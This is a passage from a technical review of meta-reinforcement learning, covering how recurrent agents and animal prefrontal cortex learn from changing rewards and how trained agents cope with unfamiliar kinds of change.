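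This view also explains why recurrent agents learn poorly when rewards are rare, since they then have little evidence for updating their beliefs. Giving an agent the output of a separate network that infers the task does not change its behavior, as expected if the agent already makes that inference itself.

The experiments do not fully support the conclusion because they do not show how the network stores or updates its knowledge of the task. With only two tasks and no noise, an agent went from complete uncertainty to complete certainty as soon as it found out where the reward was or was not. The experiments therefore could not reveal partial beliefs or gradual changes in belief.

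Ji-An and colleagues developed a more informative method for their networks of one to four gated units, which they fitted to the choices of individual animals. They summarized an agent's preference between arms 1 and 2 by

L = log(P(arm 1)/P(arm 2)),

which is zero when the agent is indifferent. They then plotted the change in L after each trial against its current value, separately for each combination of choice and outcome. Value updating and situation inference produce different pictures:

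| | Value updating | Situation inference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from an arm the agent strongly disfavors | Large change in preference | Small change |
| Miss | Moves preference towards indifference | Has the same effect as a reward from the other arm |
| Where preference can settle if one outcome keeps recurring | Arm 1, arm 2 or indifference | Arm 1 or arm 2 |

For a monkey in the swapping task, the fitted one-unit network showed all three marks of value updating. A network with two units added an unexpected detail. After a miss, the value of the chosen arm moved towards the value of the other arm:

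Q_chosen becomes Q_chosen + a_0·(Q_other − Q_chosen),

where a_0 is a constant between 0 and 1. The usual assumption in such models is that values fade towards zero. When Ji-An and colleagues built the new rule into a conventional two-value model, it predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with ordinary forgetting and nearly as well as the two-unit network.

The researchers checked the method on simulated agents whose algorithms they knew, and the tiny networks predicted those agents' choices as well as the true algorithms did. The method needs a lot of data, since the networks outperformed conventional models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per animal. For human tasks with 150 to 200 trials per person, the researchers first trained one large network on everyone's choices, then trained tiny networks to imitate its output for each individual.

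#### What a meta-trained agent had learned

Researchers can make the same plots for an agent trained to earn rewards. Ji-An and colleagues used a two-stage task. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 2 otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and these reward probabilities swap with probability 0.025 per trial.

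The informative trials are those with an unlikely transition. Suppose an agent takes action 1, lands in state 2 and gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will take action 1 again. One that takes the transitions into account will take action 2, which usually leads to state 2. Wang and colleagues had found that their trained agent behaved like the second, and they interpreted this as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent uses the transition probabilities to work out the value of each action. Such an agent would take action 2 whether it kept a running value for each state or inferred which state is currently good, as the model-based algorithm in their comparison did.

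Ji-An and colleagues trained the same agent design five times, each time from different starting weights. The agents averaged 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.68 for an agent that always chooses the better action. The trained agents' plots resembled those of Bayesian inference with a single belief, not those of model-based learning with running values. This suggests that the agents recognized which situation they were in, at least in a task with only two.

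The trained agents did not match exact inference perfectly. In exact inference, the current preference, the choice and the outcome together determine the next preference, but in the agents, the same preference could change by several different amounts after the same choice and outcome, depending on what had happened earlier. This fits Mikulik and colleagues' earlier finding that trained networks keep more of their history than an ideal learner needs. Before training had converged, the agents' plots looked unlike those of any standard model, so the agents learned situation inference late in training.

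These plots show how preferences change but don't identify which units hold the belief. An intervention like the one on precision could test that by shifting the activity along a belief direction and checking whether the next choices change accordingly. The plots also show that the agents' preferences changed differently from those of animals that had learned the same two-stage task.

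## Evidence from prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex

The evidence from animals is less direct, because researchers cannot freeze all the synapses in a brain the way they can freeze a network's weights. Much of this evidence comes from the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, where neurons respond to recent choices, recent rewards and the values of the options.

### The prefrontal theory

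In the standard account of reward learning, dopamine carries a prediction error to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, where it strengthens or weakens the synapses that link situations to actions. Two findings fit this account poorly. Prefrontal activity looks like a second, complete reward-learning procedure, and it is not obvious why the brain would need two. Dopamine responses also reflect knowledge of how a task works, as in the monkeys that looked at targets for juice.

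Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one. Their theory has three premises:

- The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that it connects to. This network receives information about what the animal perceives, does and earns, and it produces actions and a forecast of reward.
- Dopamine prediction errors slowly adjust the network's connections, including those in the striatum.
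- The animal faces a series of related tasks, so it has to keep adjusting its behavior.

All three premises come from earlier research. The new claim is that together they are enough to produce a fast learning procedure in the network's activity, as training on many bandit tasks did in the artificial agents. If so, dopamine-driven plasticity is the outer loop, and prefrontal activity carries out the inner loop.

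The simulations support this claim only for networks trained with backpropagation through time, which is not a biological procedure. They also mostly model the prefrontal cortex as one fully connected network, although its regions differ. For example, the signal that tracked volatility in people appeared in the anterior cingulate cortex, while choice values in monkeys appeared in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

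Wang and colleagues derive two testable predictions. First, disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal is initially learning a task like the two-stage task should make it harder for the animal to learn to use the transition probabilities. Second, inactivating the prefrontal cortex, or the striatal regions linked to it, should remove information about task structure from dopamine signals, because that information comes from the network's reward forecast.

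In the simulated two-stage task, the agent's prediction errors closely followed those of an algorithm that used the task's structure (r² = 0.89). Beyond that, they had almost no relation to the errors of a simpler algorithm that did not use that structure. People in a similar experiment showed a mixture of both, so the theory still has to explain the simpler component.

### Altering the dopamine signal with the weights fixed

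In an animal, the reward input that such a network needs could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine. In the second case, dopamine would slowly train the connections and also carry information about the latest outcome into the network's activity.

Wang and colleagues' sixth simulation used a task that other researchers had given to rats. One lever always gave a small reward, and the other, risky lever sometimes gave a large one. When the experimenters suppressed dopamine as a lever delivered a reward, the rats chose that lever less often. When the experimenters triggered dopamine as the risky lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often.

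In the simulation, the safe arm gave a reward of 1, and the risky arm gave 4 with probability 0.125 or 0.5, for an average of 0.5 or 2. Each episode began with five forced pulls of each arm, followed by 20 free choices. The agent had two LSTM networks. One predicted rewards and received the actual reward as input. The other chose the arms, and its only information about rewards was the prediction error.

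After about 67,000 training episodes, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and altered this error signal:

| Event | Change to the error | Resulting signal resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Risky arm pays 4 | −4 | the signal after a miss |
| Safe arm pays 1 | −1 | the signal after no reward |
| Risky arm fails to pay | +1 | the signal after a reward of 1 |

The agent's preferences shifted as the rats' had, even though its weights were fixed.

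The simulation shows that altering dopamine could change choices without changing any synapses. It does not show that this happened in the rats, because the standard account predicts shifts in the same direction. On that account, less dopamine after a reward would weaken the synapses that favor the rewarded lever. The network that made the choices also had no other source of information about rewards, so it had to react to the altered signal. Repeating the rat experiment with synaptic plasticity blocked could separate the two accounts, since the preference should still shift if dopamine acts through neural activity.

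### Blocking plasticity in mice

In *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) blocked one form of plasticity in mice's orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. They did not alter dopamine.

On each trial, the mice licked one of two spouts. The apparatus loaded each spout with water with a set probability, either 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. These probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials without a signal.

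Water stayed in a spout until the mouse collected it, so the longer the mouse went without choosing a spout, the more likely that spout was to hold water. After eight choices in a row of the 0.6 spout, the 0.1 spout has a 0.61 chance of holding water, which makes it the slightly better choice.

Hattori and colleagues also trained five networks of 100 ungated units on this task with advantage actor-critic. Each session lasted 500 trials, and the weights changed only between sessions, so the networks had to learn from trial to trial through their recurrent activity. Hattori and colleagues point out that a network whose weights changed after every trial would learn to rely on those changes instead. The networks therefore illustrate the theory, but only the experiments on mice can test it.

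To measure how much a mouse or a network relied on past outcomes, they fitted its choices in each session with

log(P(left)/P(right)) = sum over i = 1, …, 5 of [β_i·(rL_i − rR_i) + κ_i·(cL_i − cR_i)] + bias.

Here rL_i is 1 if the left spout gave a reward i trials ago and 0 otherwise, cL_i is 1 if the animal chose left on that trial, and rR_i and cR_i are the same for the right. The weights β measure the influence of past rewards, and κ measures the tendency to repeat or alternate choices whatever the outcome.

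β grew with training in both mice and networks. The networks also learned to alternate between spouts, which takes advantage of the water that builds up in the spout not being chosen. The mice did not learn to alternate, so their strategy differed from the networks'.

#### Learning across sessions and within them

The plasticity experiments targeted CaMKII, an enzyme central to strengthening synapses. Hattori and colleagues made neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex produce a CaMKII inhibitor that works only under blue light, and switched on the light for three seconds after every choice. The inhibitor stops new strengthening without undoing earlier strengthening. In brain slices, it prevented the growth at synapses that normally accompanies strengthening and did not change how the neurons fired.

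Five mice with the inhibitor and five littermates without it trained for 30 sessions. The groups did not differ over the first five days. From day 6 on, the mice with the inhibitor chose the richer spout less often and relied less on past rewards, and these differences were still clear on days 21 to 30. The mice with the inhibitor still learned, but more slowly.

Five other mice learned the task without interference. Once the mice's behavior was stable, Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity on every other day, ten days in all. They detected no change in performance or in how the mice used past rewards.

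In a third experiment, they used light to silence the orbitofrontal cortex of six expert mice on about 13% of trials, from half a second after the previous trial ended until the mouse could choose. The influence of past rewards largely disappeared on those trials. Each mouse relied instead on a preference for one side, which drifted over days, and its choices did not become more random. Control mice that received the same light but lacked the light-sensitive protein showed no significant change.

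| Manipulation of orbitofrontal cortex | Learning across sessions | Use of recent rewards by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking CaMKII-dependent plasticity | Slower | No detectable change |
| Silencing activity | Not tested | Largely lost |

Blocking CaMKII-dependent strengthening of orbitofrontal synapses had no detectable effect on experts, even though the same treatment was strong enough to slow learning over days. This suggests that experts did not rely on this process to learn from each outcome. They did need activity in the region. The theory predicts this pattern because it holds that slow learning occurs in the weights and fast learning in activity.

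The evidence for this separation is limited. Five mice is a small sample for establishing that a treatment has no effect. The inhibitor also leaves other kinds of plasticity intact, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases, and it does not affect synapses in other regions. The treated mice may still have improved because some slow learning takes place in those regions as well, or because the block was incomplete.

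Another difficulty with the silencing experiment is that the influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one. The silencing lasted between 6.5 and 9 seconds and, if complete, should have erased any record held only in orbitofrontal activity. Some of the recovery could come from the reward on the silenced trial itself, which arrived after the light went off. Otherwise, either the silencing was incomplete or a record survived elsewhere, in another region's activity or in synapses. Experts may therefore need orbitofrontal activity to use their reward history, even if that activity doesn't store it.

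#### Value signals during training

Hattori and colleagues also recorded from the same groups of neurons in seven mice over weeks of training. Slow drifts in neural activity can match slow drifts in value by coincidence, so they tested whether trial-to-trial changes in activity reflected changes in value over the same trials.

The activity carried information about the value of the last chosen side, the sum of the two values and the difference between them. All three signals grew stronger with training in the networks, but only the first two did in the mice. Those two were also stronger in sessions where the mice's behavior depended more on past rewards. Although the difference should determine the choice, Hattori and colleagues conclude that the strength of its signal did not limit the mice's use of past rewards.

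In both mice and networks, the activity pattern representing each value varied from session to session early in training and later stabilized. The way past rewards influenced choices stabilized at the same time. We would expect this if slow plasticity were building a fast learning procedure, but these recordings are correlational.

### Prefrontal activity around a reversal

Faster recordings show more clearly how a single outcome changes prefrontal activity. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* (Kim, Chow and Averbeck, 2025) analysed recordings from two monkeys on a swapping task like the one described at the start. In each of eight sessions, the electrodes recorded 573 to 1,023 neurons at once in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

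The researchers combined the activity of these neurons into a single number x, chosen to track the probability that a swap had occurred. It generally rose after a miss and fell after a reward, and it peaked on the trial when the monkey changed its preference. They described its course with

x_(k+1) = x_k + R_k,

where R_k is the average change in x after a reward or after a miss on trial k. The predictions agreed well with the recordings. Some of this agreement is built in, though, because Kim and colleagues estimated R_k separately for each trial before and after the monkey's switch. These averages already contain the typical rise and fall of x around the switch.

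At the start of each trial, x was steady, and small deviations from its average died away. It rose quickly when the options appeared, then fell until the reward, whereas a simple store of evidence would have held x constant until the next outcome. A fitted model predicted the rest of the path from the value of x at the start of the trial, with an average error of 13% of the path's height. It did better than a model trained with starting values from shuffled trials on 86% of test trials. The record of past outcomes can therefore persist while the activity that carries it keeps changing, as in the loops that Li, Wu and colleagues found in artificial agents.

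Kim and colleagues compared the monkeys with 40 recurrent networks, whose activity followed similar paths. Raising x in the networks before a choice made them switch earlier, and lowering it made them switch later. The researchers did not intervene in the monkeys, so the evidence from them is only correlational. On the trial before a switch, random increases in x tended to accompany decreases in the activity that represented the current choice.

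Kim and colleagues trained these networks to copy target choices rather than learn from reward. The target choices switched a few trials after the point where a Bayesian model estimated that the reversal had occurred. They note that Wang and colleagues' networks, which did learn from reward, showed a similar gradual shift in activity around a reversal. If both kinds of training lead to such similar activity, a resemblance between a network and a brain is weak evidence about how the brain acquired that activity.

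The journal *eLife* published an assessment alongside the article by Kim and colleagues, which rates the findings "valuable" but the evidence incomplete, because of how the researchers trained the networks and analysed their dynamics. The reviews published with *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* give more detail:

- One reviewer objected that lining up trials on the inferred switch makes some results true almost by design, such as the fall in x afterwards. Lining them up on the actual swap would have avoided this.
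- The same reviewer questioned the target choices, because the Bayesian model placed each swap with hindsight, using outcomes from the whole block.
- Another reviewer found it hard to judge how far the networks and the recordings are comparable.

The researchers replied that they had followed an earlier study, in which prefrontal activity predicted the monkeys' switches. They agreed that training the networks directly on the task would be more natural.

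Even without the networks, the recordings show that prefrontal activity carries a quantity that changes with each outcome roughly as a belief about a swap should. But these monkeys already knew the task, so the recordings cannot show how slow learning shaped the updates.

### Rats that learned a new reward rule

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, followed the medial prefrontal cortex of four rats while the rats learned a new rule about rewards. The maze had three patches with two reward ports each, and each port gave a reward with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At first, these probabilities stayed fixed for 60 trials at a time. Then the researchers added depletion. Each time a rat returned to a port without leaving the patch, the port's reward probability was only 0.8 times what it had been, so 0.8 fell to 0.64 and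 then to 0.51. It recovered as soon as the rat moved to another patch. (Sun and colleagues describe the discount as "80%", but in their behavioral model a factor of 1 means no depletion and 0.8 is the true rate.)

Under this rule, a rat that has just been rewarded several times should expect less from the same patch, and a patch it left depleted is worth visiting again. Within a week, the rats had begun to make brief trips to a poorer patch and then return to the best one, often even when they had just received a reward at the poorer patch.

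The researchers estimated a "switch value" from the rats' choices, which is high when leaving the current patch looks attractive. They trained decoders to read this value from the activity of 70 to 500 neurons, and the decoders explained 15% to 60% of its variance. On average, individual neurons responded to value about as strongly late in training as on the first day, but the way the population's activity moved from trial to trial changed.

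Sun and colleagues compared the decoded switch value when a rat left a patch with the value when it next entered the same patch, before any new outcome. The value should be much lower on return if the rat expects the patch to have refilled. The drop was modest on the first day, but by days 5 to 7 it was larger in three of the four rats. The researchers had trained the decoders only on trials when the rat stayed in a patch, so the decoders had not simply learned this drop in training.

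The effect of a reward also changed over training. Early on, a reward in a newly entered patch lowered the decoded switch value, as expected if the rat took it as a reason to stay. Late in training, the value rose even after a reward. A delta rule with a learning rate between 0 and 1 cannot produce this rise, because a reward can only raise its estimate of the current option. The decoders' training labels may have contributed to this result, since they came from a behavioral model that included depletion. But Sun and colleagues saw a similar change when they grouped trials by how soon the rat left the patch, without using the model's values.

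The rats' behavior changed at the same time, which makes the recordings harder to interpret. Late in training, the rats left patches sooner, and more often right after a reward, so activity that only prepared them to leave would also have changed. The researchers did not manipulate or measure synapses. Their results fit the idea that slow learning changes the way fast updates work, but don't show where either kind of learning takes place.

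### Rival explanations

The prefrontal theory claims that slow learning shapes a fast learning procedure and that this procedure runs in neural activity. Fast synaptic changes would contradict only the second claim. The artificial agent MetODS, which does its fast learning in its connections, shows that such a system can work. A brain could do something similar with synaptic changes that do not depend on CaMKII, in which case Hattori and colleagues' expert mice would still have behaved as they did.

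An older competing explanation is that fast learning happens in the striatum. In the standard account, striatal synapses store the value of each spout and change after every outcome. The orbitofrontal cortex might provide information that the striatum needs to use those values. If so, blocking orbitofrontal plasticity would leave an expert animal's fast learning intact, but silencing the region would disrupt the animal's choices. Slow learning could still require orbitofrontal plasticity to develop that information. This account also explains why the influence of past rewards returned after a silenced trial.

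Wang and colleagues include the striatum in their prefrontal network, so the disagreement is about whether striatal synapses change fast enough to support learning from single trials. Blocking plasticity in the striatum of expert mice would test this directly. Recordings from non-human primates in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* support different roles for particular cortical and subcortical areas, another reason not to treat the circuit as one uniform network.

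A third possibility is that the animals had become familiar with a few situations and worked out which one they were in. Kim and colleagues' monkeys had to distinguish only two reward schedules within a block, and Hattori and colleagues' mice faced four pairs of reward probabilities in a fixed order. This explanation overlaps with the theory, because agents trained for reward can also learn to infer their situation, as Ji-An and colleagues' agents seemed to do on the two-stage task. The two explanations differ more clearly when an animal has to learn about something it has never encountered.

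In a classic experiment, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After six trials, the experimenter brought two new objects. Experienced monkeys needed only one trial with each pair to learn which object to choose. They could not have memorized the answer because the objects were new, but they had only two possibilities to tell apart. Wang and colleagues simulated the experiment by training 50 networks on a version with pictures. Fourteen of them reached the highest level of performance, and these also needed only one trial with new pictures.

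This shows that a learned procedure can carry over to new objects when the rule stays the same. The reversal experiments did not test whether it carries over to new patterns of change. Reward probabilities always changed after about 60 to 80 trials for the mice and always swapped once near the middle of a block for the monkeys, so the animals could have relied on a single learned assumption about when changes come.

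## Changes unlike those seen in training

Like these animals, most of the networks had trained on the pattern of change that they met in the test. An agent may also face changes that its training never included. How well it copes is likely to depend on what is new about them, so it helps to separate five cases:

| Case | Training, for example | Test, for example |
|---|---|---|
| New values within the trained range | Arms that pay with probability 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 | An arm that pays with probability 0.3 |
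| New rate of change | A swap every 25 trials on average | A swap every 250 trials |
| New kind of change | Sudden jumps, or linked arms | Gradual drift, or arms that change independently |
| Longer run | Episodes of 100 trials | An episode of 1,000 trials |
| Any change after fixed rewards | Probabilities that never change within an episode | One change point |

Many published tests of generalization give the agent a new task that does not change. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt with fixed weights, Run and Ding (2026) argue that such tests do not show whether an agent can recover after a shift. All of the agent's observations remain valid evidence in an unchanging task, but after a change some of them are misleading, and the agent has to work out which.

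### Any change after training on fixed rewards

The ideal learner for fixed rewards weighs all past outcomes equally, which makes it slow to respond to a change. Suppose it starts from a uniform prior (every reward probability equally likely) and sees an arm give 40 rewards in 50 pulls, after which the arm's reward probability drops to 0.2. Its estimate at the drop is 41/52, or 0.79. After m more pulls, which bring 0.2m rewards on average, the estimate is about

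(41 + 0.2m)/(52 + m),

and this reaches one half at m = 50.

The delay grows with the number of pulls before the drop. If the arm had given 400 rewards in 500 pulls by then, the estimate would take another 500 pulls to fall to one half.

The reward lost this way depends on the other arm. Suppose the other arm now gives a reward with probability 0.8, so that each pull of the old favorite loses 0.6 of a reward on average. A learner that treats the arms as linked switches when its estimate for the old favorite falls below one half, after losing about 30 rewards. If the arms are instead independent, and the learner has pulled the other arm only ten times and received two rewards, it estimates that arm's reward probability at 3/12, or 0.25. If it always picks the arm with the higher estimate, it will stay with the old favorite for about 560 more pulls.

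A trained network may depart from this ideal by forgetting old outcomes and recovering sooner, or it may behave erratically because training has not prepared it for such a history. Among sequences of 100 pulls in which an arm with a fixed reward probability gives 50 rewards, only about one in a billion has 40 of those rewards in the first half. Wang and colleagues trained their two-armed bandit network on 20,000 episodes, so training did almost nothing to shape its behavior after an abrupt drop in rewards.

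Wang and colleagues trained some agents on bandits with fixed rewards, but they do not report running those agents on the bandits with changing rewards from the same 2016 paper. Doing so would have directly tested how the agents handle changes unlike those seen in training.

### New reward values

In a 2018 simulation by Wang and colleagues, an arm's reward probability rose while the network did not choose it. The two arms' starting probabilities always added up to 0.5. During training they came from the ranges 0 to 0.1, 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, and the test also included values from the gaps between these ranges. With its weights frozen, the network still divided its choices roughly in proportion to the rewards when the starting probabilities came from the gaps.

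This is a mild test because every held-out value is within 0.05 of a trained one and the arms recover by the same rule as before. The result also does not show that the network identified the new values, since a network can match its choices to its recent rewards without working out the starting probabilities.

The 2016 experiments with fixed rewards include larger differences between training and testing. Wang and colleagues trained agents on linked arms that gave rewards with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 (easy), 0.25 and 0.75 (medium) or 0.4 and 0.6 (hard), then tested every agent on every version. Agents trained on the easy or medium version did about as well on the hard version as agents trained on it, or slightly better. They also did well when the probabilities could take any value. Agents trained on the hard version did relatively poorly on the others.

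Different assumptions about the arms cannot explain this asymmetry, because the ideal strategy is the same in all these versions. With linked arms, the ideal agent does not need to explore and plays whichever arm has more evidence in its favor, however far apart the two probabilities are.

Imperfect training is a more likely cause. Choosing the wrong arm reduces the expected reward by 0.8 per trial in the easy version but only 0.2 in the hard one, where outcomes are also noisier. The hard version therefore gives the network a weaker signal about which strategy works. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may be the cause.

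The result may not hold when rewards change, because the ideal strategy then depends on the gap between the arms' reward probabilities. When even the good arm misses 40% of the time, a miss is weaker evidence that the arms have swapped, so a learner should wait for more misses before it switches.

Values beyond the trained range are harder for agents to handle. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tested RL² agents on simulated robot tasks with a hidden goal in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*. The agents had trained on goals within one region, and their performance fell as the test goals moved farther outside it. They had learned to search the training region efficiently, so they looked in the wrong place when the goal was outside it.

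### New rates of change

A moderately wrong assumption about the rate of change costs an ideal predictor little. Suppose the true hazard rate is h and the predictor assumes g. If it could see the change points, its extra log loss per outcome would be the KL divergence between the two rates:

h·log(h/g) + (1 − h)·log((1 − h)/(1 − g)).

Hiding the change points can only make the two rates harder to tell apart, so the actual extra loss is no larger than this.

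| True hazard rate | Assumed hazard rate | Most it can cost, in bits per outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.009 |
| 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 0.04 | 0 | No finite limit |

When the two rates differ by a factor of ten, the limit is about twice as high for a learner that expects too few changes as for one that expects too many. The formula gives no guarantee for a learner that expects no changes.

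In experiments on prediction, Foucault and Meyniel found that their gated networks still performed well at hazard rates that differed from the one in training. However, networks trained with more frequent changes revised their predictions more during the test.

The 2018 volatility simulation by Wang and colleagues in effect tests this case for agents that choose, although they do not present it that way. In volatile periods, the average swap rate was 0.2 per trial in training and 0.04 in the test, yet the fitted learning rates still rose in the test. This suggests that the agents can still adjust their learning rates when the swap rate is new. The simulation does not measure how much reward the agents lost because of the mismatch, which would require a comparison with an agent trained on the test schedule. Tuzsus and colleagues similarly found that networks trained at medium volatility adapted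 fairly well to other speeds of drift.

### New kinds of change

A wrong assumption about how the arms are related can do more damage. Wang and colleagues found that training on any of the linked versions made agents do worse on arms with independent probabilities. Suppose two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and an agent that assumes they are linked starts with the 0.6 arm. It treats each reward as evidence that the other arm is bad. Once rewards outnumber misses by three, the chance that misses ever catch up is (0.4/0.6)³, or about 30%, so the agent will often stay with the 0.6 arm for good and lose 0.3 of a reward per trial on average.

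Testing on linked arms after training on independent ones does less harm than the reverse. Agents trained on independent arms did worse on linked arms than agents trained for them, but only because they did not use the link between the arms as evidence. They had not learned a false assumption that would lead them away from the better arm.

The rewards in these tests were fixed within each episode. If the arms changed independently, an agent trained on linked arms might do even worse, because it never had a reason during training to return to a neglected arm and check whether its rewards had improved.

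Foucault and Meyniel found a similar asymmetry in prediction. They trained some networks on sequences in which the chance of a one depends on the previous symbol. These networks also did well on sequences without this dependence, which are a special case. Networks trained only on the simpler sequences did much worse on those with the dependence. Suppose each symbol differs from the one before it with probability 0.9. Half of all symbols are ones, so a network that tracks only the overall rate can at best predict 0.5 every time, which gives a log loss of one bit per symbol. A predictor that uses the dependence can reduce this to 0.47 bits.

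Some structural differences matter less. Prediction scores hardly depended on whether the two probabilities in these sequences had jumped together or separately in training.

Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on PTW data, in which changes tend to fall at the halves and quarters of a sequence, and tested them on data with segment lengths drawn uniformly from 1 to 256. The PTW algorithm itself is poorly suited to such data. To place a change after step 100 of 256, it has to split the sequence at 128, 64, 96, 112 and 104 before it can split at 100, so it restarts its counts at five places where no change occurred. It gives this division a prior probability of 2⁻¹³, compared with 2⁻³ for a single change at step 128.

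The networks performed slightly better than PTW on the new schedule. Designs that had matched PTW more closely on the training data seemed less robust to the change. One possible reason is that a network that matches PTW less closely has a less precise assumption about where changes fall, which helps when they fall somewhere else. With only five network designs, this pattern is weak evidence at most. Networks trained on LIN data closely matched LIN's performance on both the old and new schedules. A network that closely approximates an ideal learner should therefore make similar errors when that learner's assumptions fail.

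### Longer runs

Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on PTW sequences of 256 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096 steps. The networks' regret grew relative to PTW's, but they still predicted reasonably well, and their recurrent activity did not break down. The LSTM networks, with or without an extra memory store, did best.

Changes were also less frequent in the longer sequences. PTW produces an average of four change points in 256 steps but only six in 4,096, or one change in 64 steps compared with one in 683. The likely positions of the changes moved too. In a sequence of 512 steps, the most likely change point is step 256, where the training sequences had ended. The recurrent networks gave too little probability to a change there, so they did better than PTW when no change came at that step and worse when one did.

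In one example of 512 steps without any change, an LSTM network fell behind mostly around steps 128 and 384. Step 128 was the most likely change point in training, and 384 is a multiple of 128. The network had apparently learned something about when changes come, and it still partly followed that timing when there were none.

Sequences with a constant hazard rate would test the effect of length more cleanly. The ideal learner follows the same rule at every step of such a sequence, so any decline in a network's performance would come from length alone.

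Bandit agents might have more trouble than predictors with episodes longer than those in training. Wang and colleagues' 2016 agents received the trial number as an input, and in an episode of 1,000 trials this number would reach ten times its highest value in training. Such an agent may also have learned to stop exploring as it approaches trial 100, when its training episodes ended.

### Gaps in the tests

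For recurrent agents that choose between arms while the rewards change, these experiments cover new reward values and new rates of change, both only in part. Several cases remain untested in them:

- an agent trained on jumps that then meets gradual drift;
- an agent trained on linked changes that then meets independent ones;
- a run much longer than those in training;
- an agent trained on fixed rewards that then meets any change at all.

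The evidence on new schedules and longer runs comes from networks that only make predictions. An agent trained on jumps in reward could struggle with slow drift, because it may update strongly only after a burst of surprising outcomes, which drift may never produce.

Run and Ding note that the field has no shared standard for reporting how agents handle change. They recommend measuring recovery after a shift and regret against the best choice at each moment, while varying how often changes occur and how visible they are. Average reward can hide a slow recovery. If an agent takes 50 trials to abandon an arm that has become worse by 0.6, its average reward over 1,000 trials falls by only 0.03.

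### Wider training distributions

The obvious response to all five cases is to include more kinds of change in training. In theory, a predictor would lose little accuracy as a result. Suppose a tenth of the training sequences contain changes and the rest have fixed rewards. A result on mixtures by Genewein and colleagues implies that the ideal predictor for this training set loses at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, over a whole fixed-reward sequence, compared with a predictor designed for fixed rewards. On a changing sequence, it loses at most log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, compared with a predictor designed for the changes in training.

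These limits assume that the network reaches the ideal, which becomes harder as the training set grows more varied. Genewein and colleagues cite an image classification study in which Kirsch and colleagues built up to 2²⁴ tasks by scrambling the inputs and labels of handwritten digits. In that study, a general learning procedure emerged only when the tasks were varied enough and the network was large enough. The limits also concern prediction, so they do not measure how much reward a bandit agent would lose.

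A designer can only include changes that come to mind, and the theory gives no such guarantee for the rest.

### Training for the worst tasks

Ajay and colleagues try to cover tasks near the training distribution without listing them. They train an agent to do as well as possible on the least favorable set of tasks within a certain distance ε of the original distribution p:

minimize over policies π: the maximum, over task distributions q within ε of p, of the expected regret of π on q.

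Preparing an agent for unfamiliar goals can make it slower to find familiar ones. In a simplified problem like the one they analyse, an agent visits one place per episode until it finds a hidden goal, then keeps returning there. Suppose there are 100 places and all the training goals lie in ten of them. An agent trained only on these goals picks among the ten places at random, so it needs ten episodes on average to find a familiar goal and never finds one elsewhere. An agent prepared for a tenth of the goals to lie elsewhere should spend half its search visits on the other 90 places. It then needs 20 episodes on average to find a familiar goal and 180 to find an unfamiliar one.

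Because no single ε suits every situation, Ajay and colleagues train several agents, from one with ε at zero to one prepared for large shifts. They generate the new tasks with a learned model of the training tasks. During the test, they use Thompson sampling to choose among the agents, treating each as an arm of a bandit, and gradually settle on the one that gets the most reward.

On four simulated control tasks, this method matched or beat RL² and two other meta-reinforcement learning methods. Its advantage grew as the test tasks differed more from the training tasks, although its own performance also fell. The selection took 250 rounds of one or more episodes each, and Ajay and colleagues trained the competing agents for the same number of additional rounds. An agent trained only for large shifts did poorly when the shift was small.

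The method assumes that the shift stays the same throughout the test. If the best agent kept changing, choosing among the agents would itself be a bandit problem with changing rewards, and ordinary Thompson sampling could keep choosing an agent that used to be best. The training idea could still apply to changing rewards, for instance by preparing an agent for the least favorable hazard rate in some range.

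### Tracking the task or detecting the change

Another approach moves the tracking out of the recurrent network and into a separate component. Poiani, Tirinzoni and Restelli (2021), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity*, describe an agent called TRIO for tasks that change from one episode to the next. It works in three steps:

1. During an episode, an inference network estimates the numbers that define the current task, such as the friction of a golf course, and its uncertainty about them.
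2. A policy chooses actions based on the current situation and this estimate.
3. After the episode, a curve-fitting method called a Gaussian process extends the series of past estimates to forecast the next task. The forecast is the starting belief for the next episode.

TRIO does not need training on the pattern of change, because it fits a curve to the changes during the test. In a simulated minigolf game where friction rose and fell smoothly, it did as well as a version that knew the true distribution of each upcoming task. RL² began every episode with soft exploratory strokes, which wasted shots when friction was high.

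In another test, friction rose steadily and then dropped abruptly when workers repaired the course. TRIO extrapolated the rise, so it hit the ball too hard, overshot the hole and needed a few episodes to recover. Curve fitting thus helps with drift and regular cycles but can worsen performance after an unexpected jump. TRIO also needs the true task parameters during training, and its tasks stay fixed within each episode.

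*TIMRL* (2025) instead uses an inference network that represents the agent's belief about the task as a mixture of several bell curves, where earlier methods used a single one. A mixture can express that one of two quite different situations holds without also covering the range between them. The paper reports that simulated robots adapted better in changing environments.

A simpler approach is to use a change detector. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) proposes that an agent follow the best policy for its current model of the environment, use a statistical test to watch for a change, and start learning a new model when the test detects one. One could add such a test to a recurrent agent trained on fixed rewards and reset the agent's hidden state each time the test detects a change. The agent would then start afresh, as it did at the beginning of every training episode.

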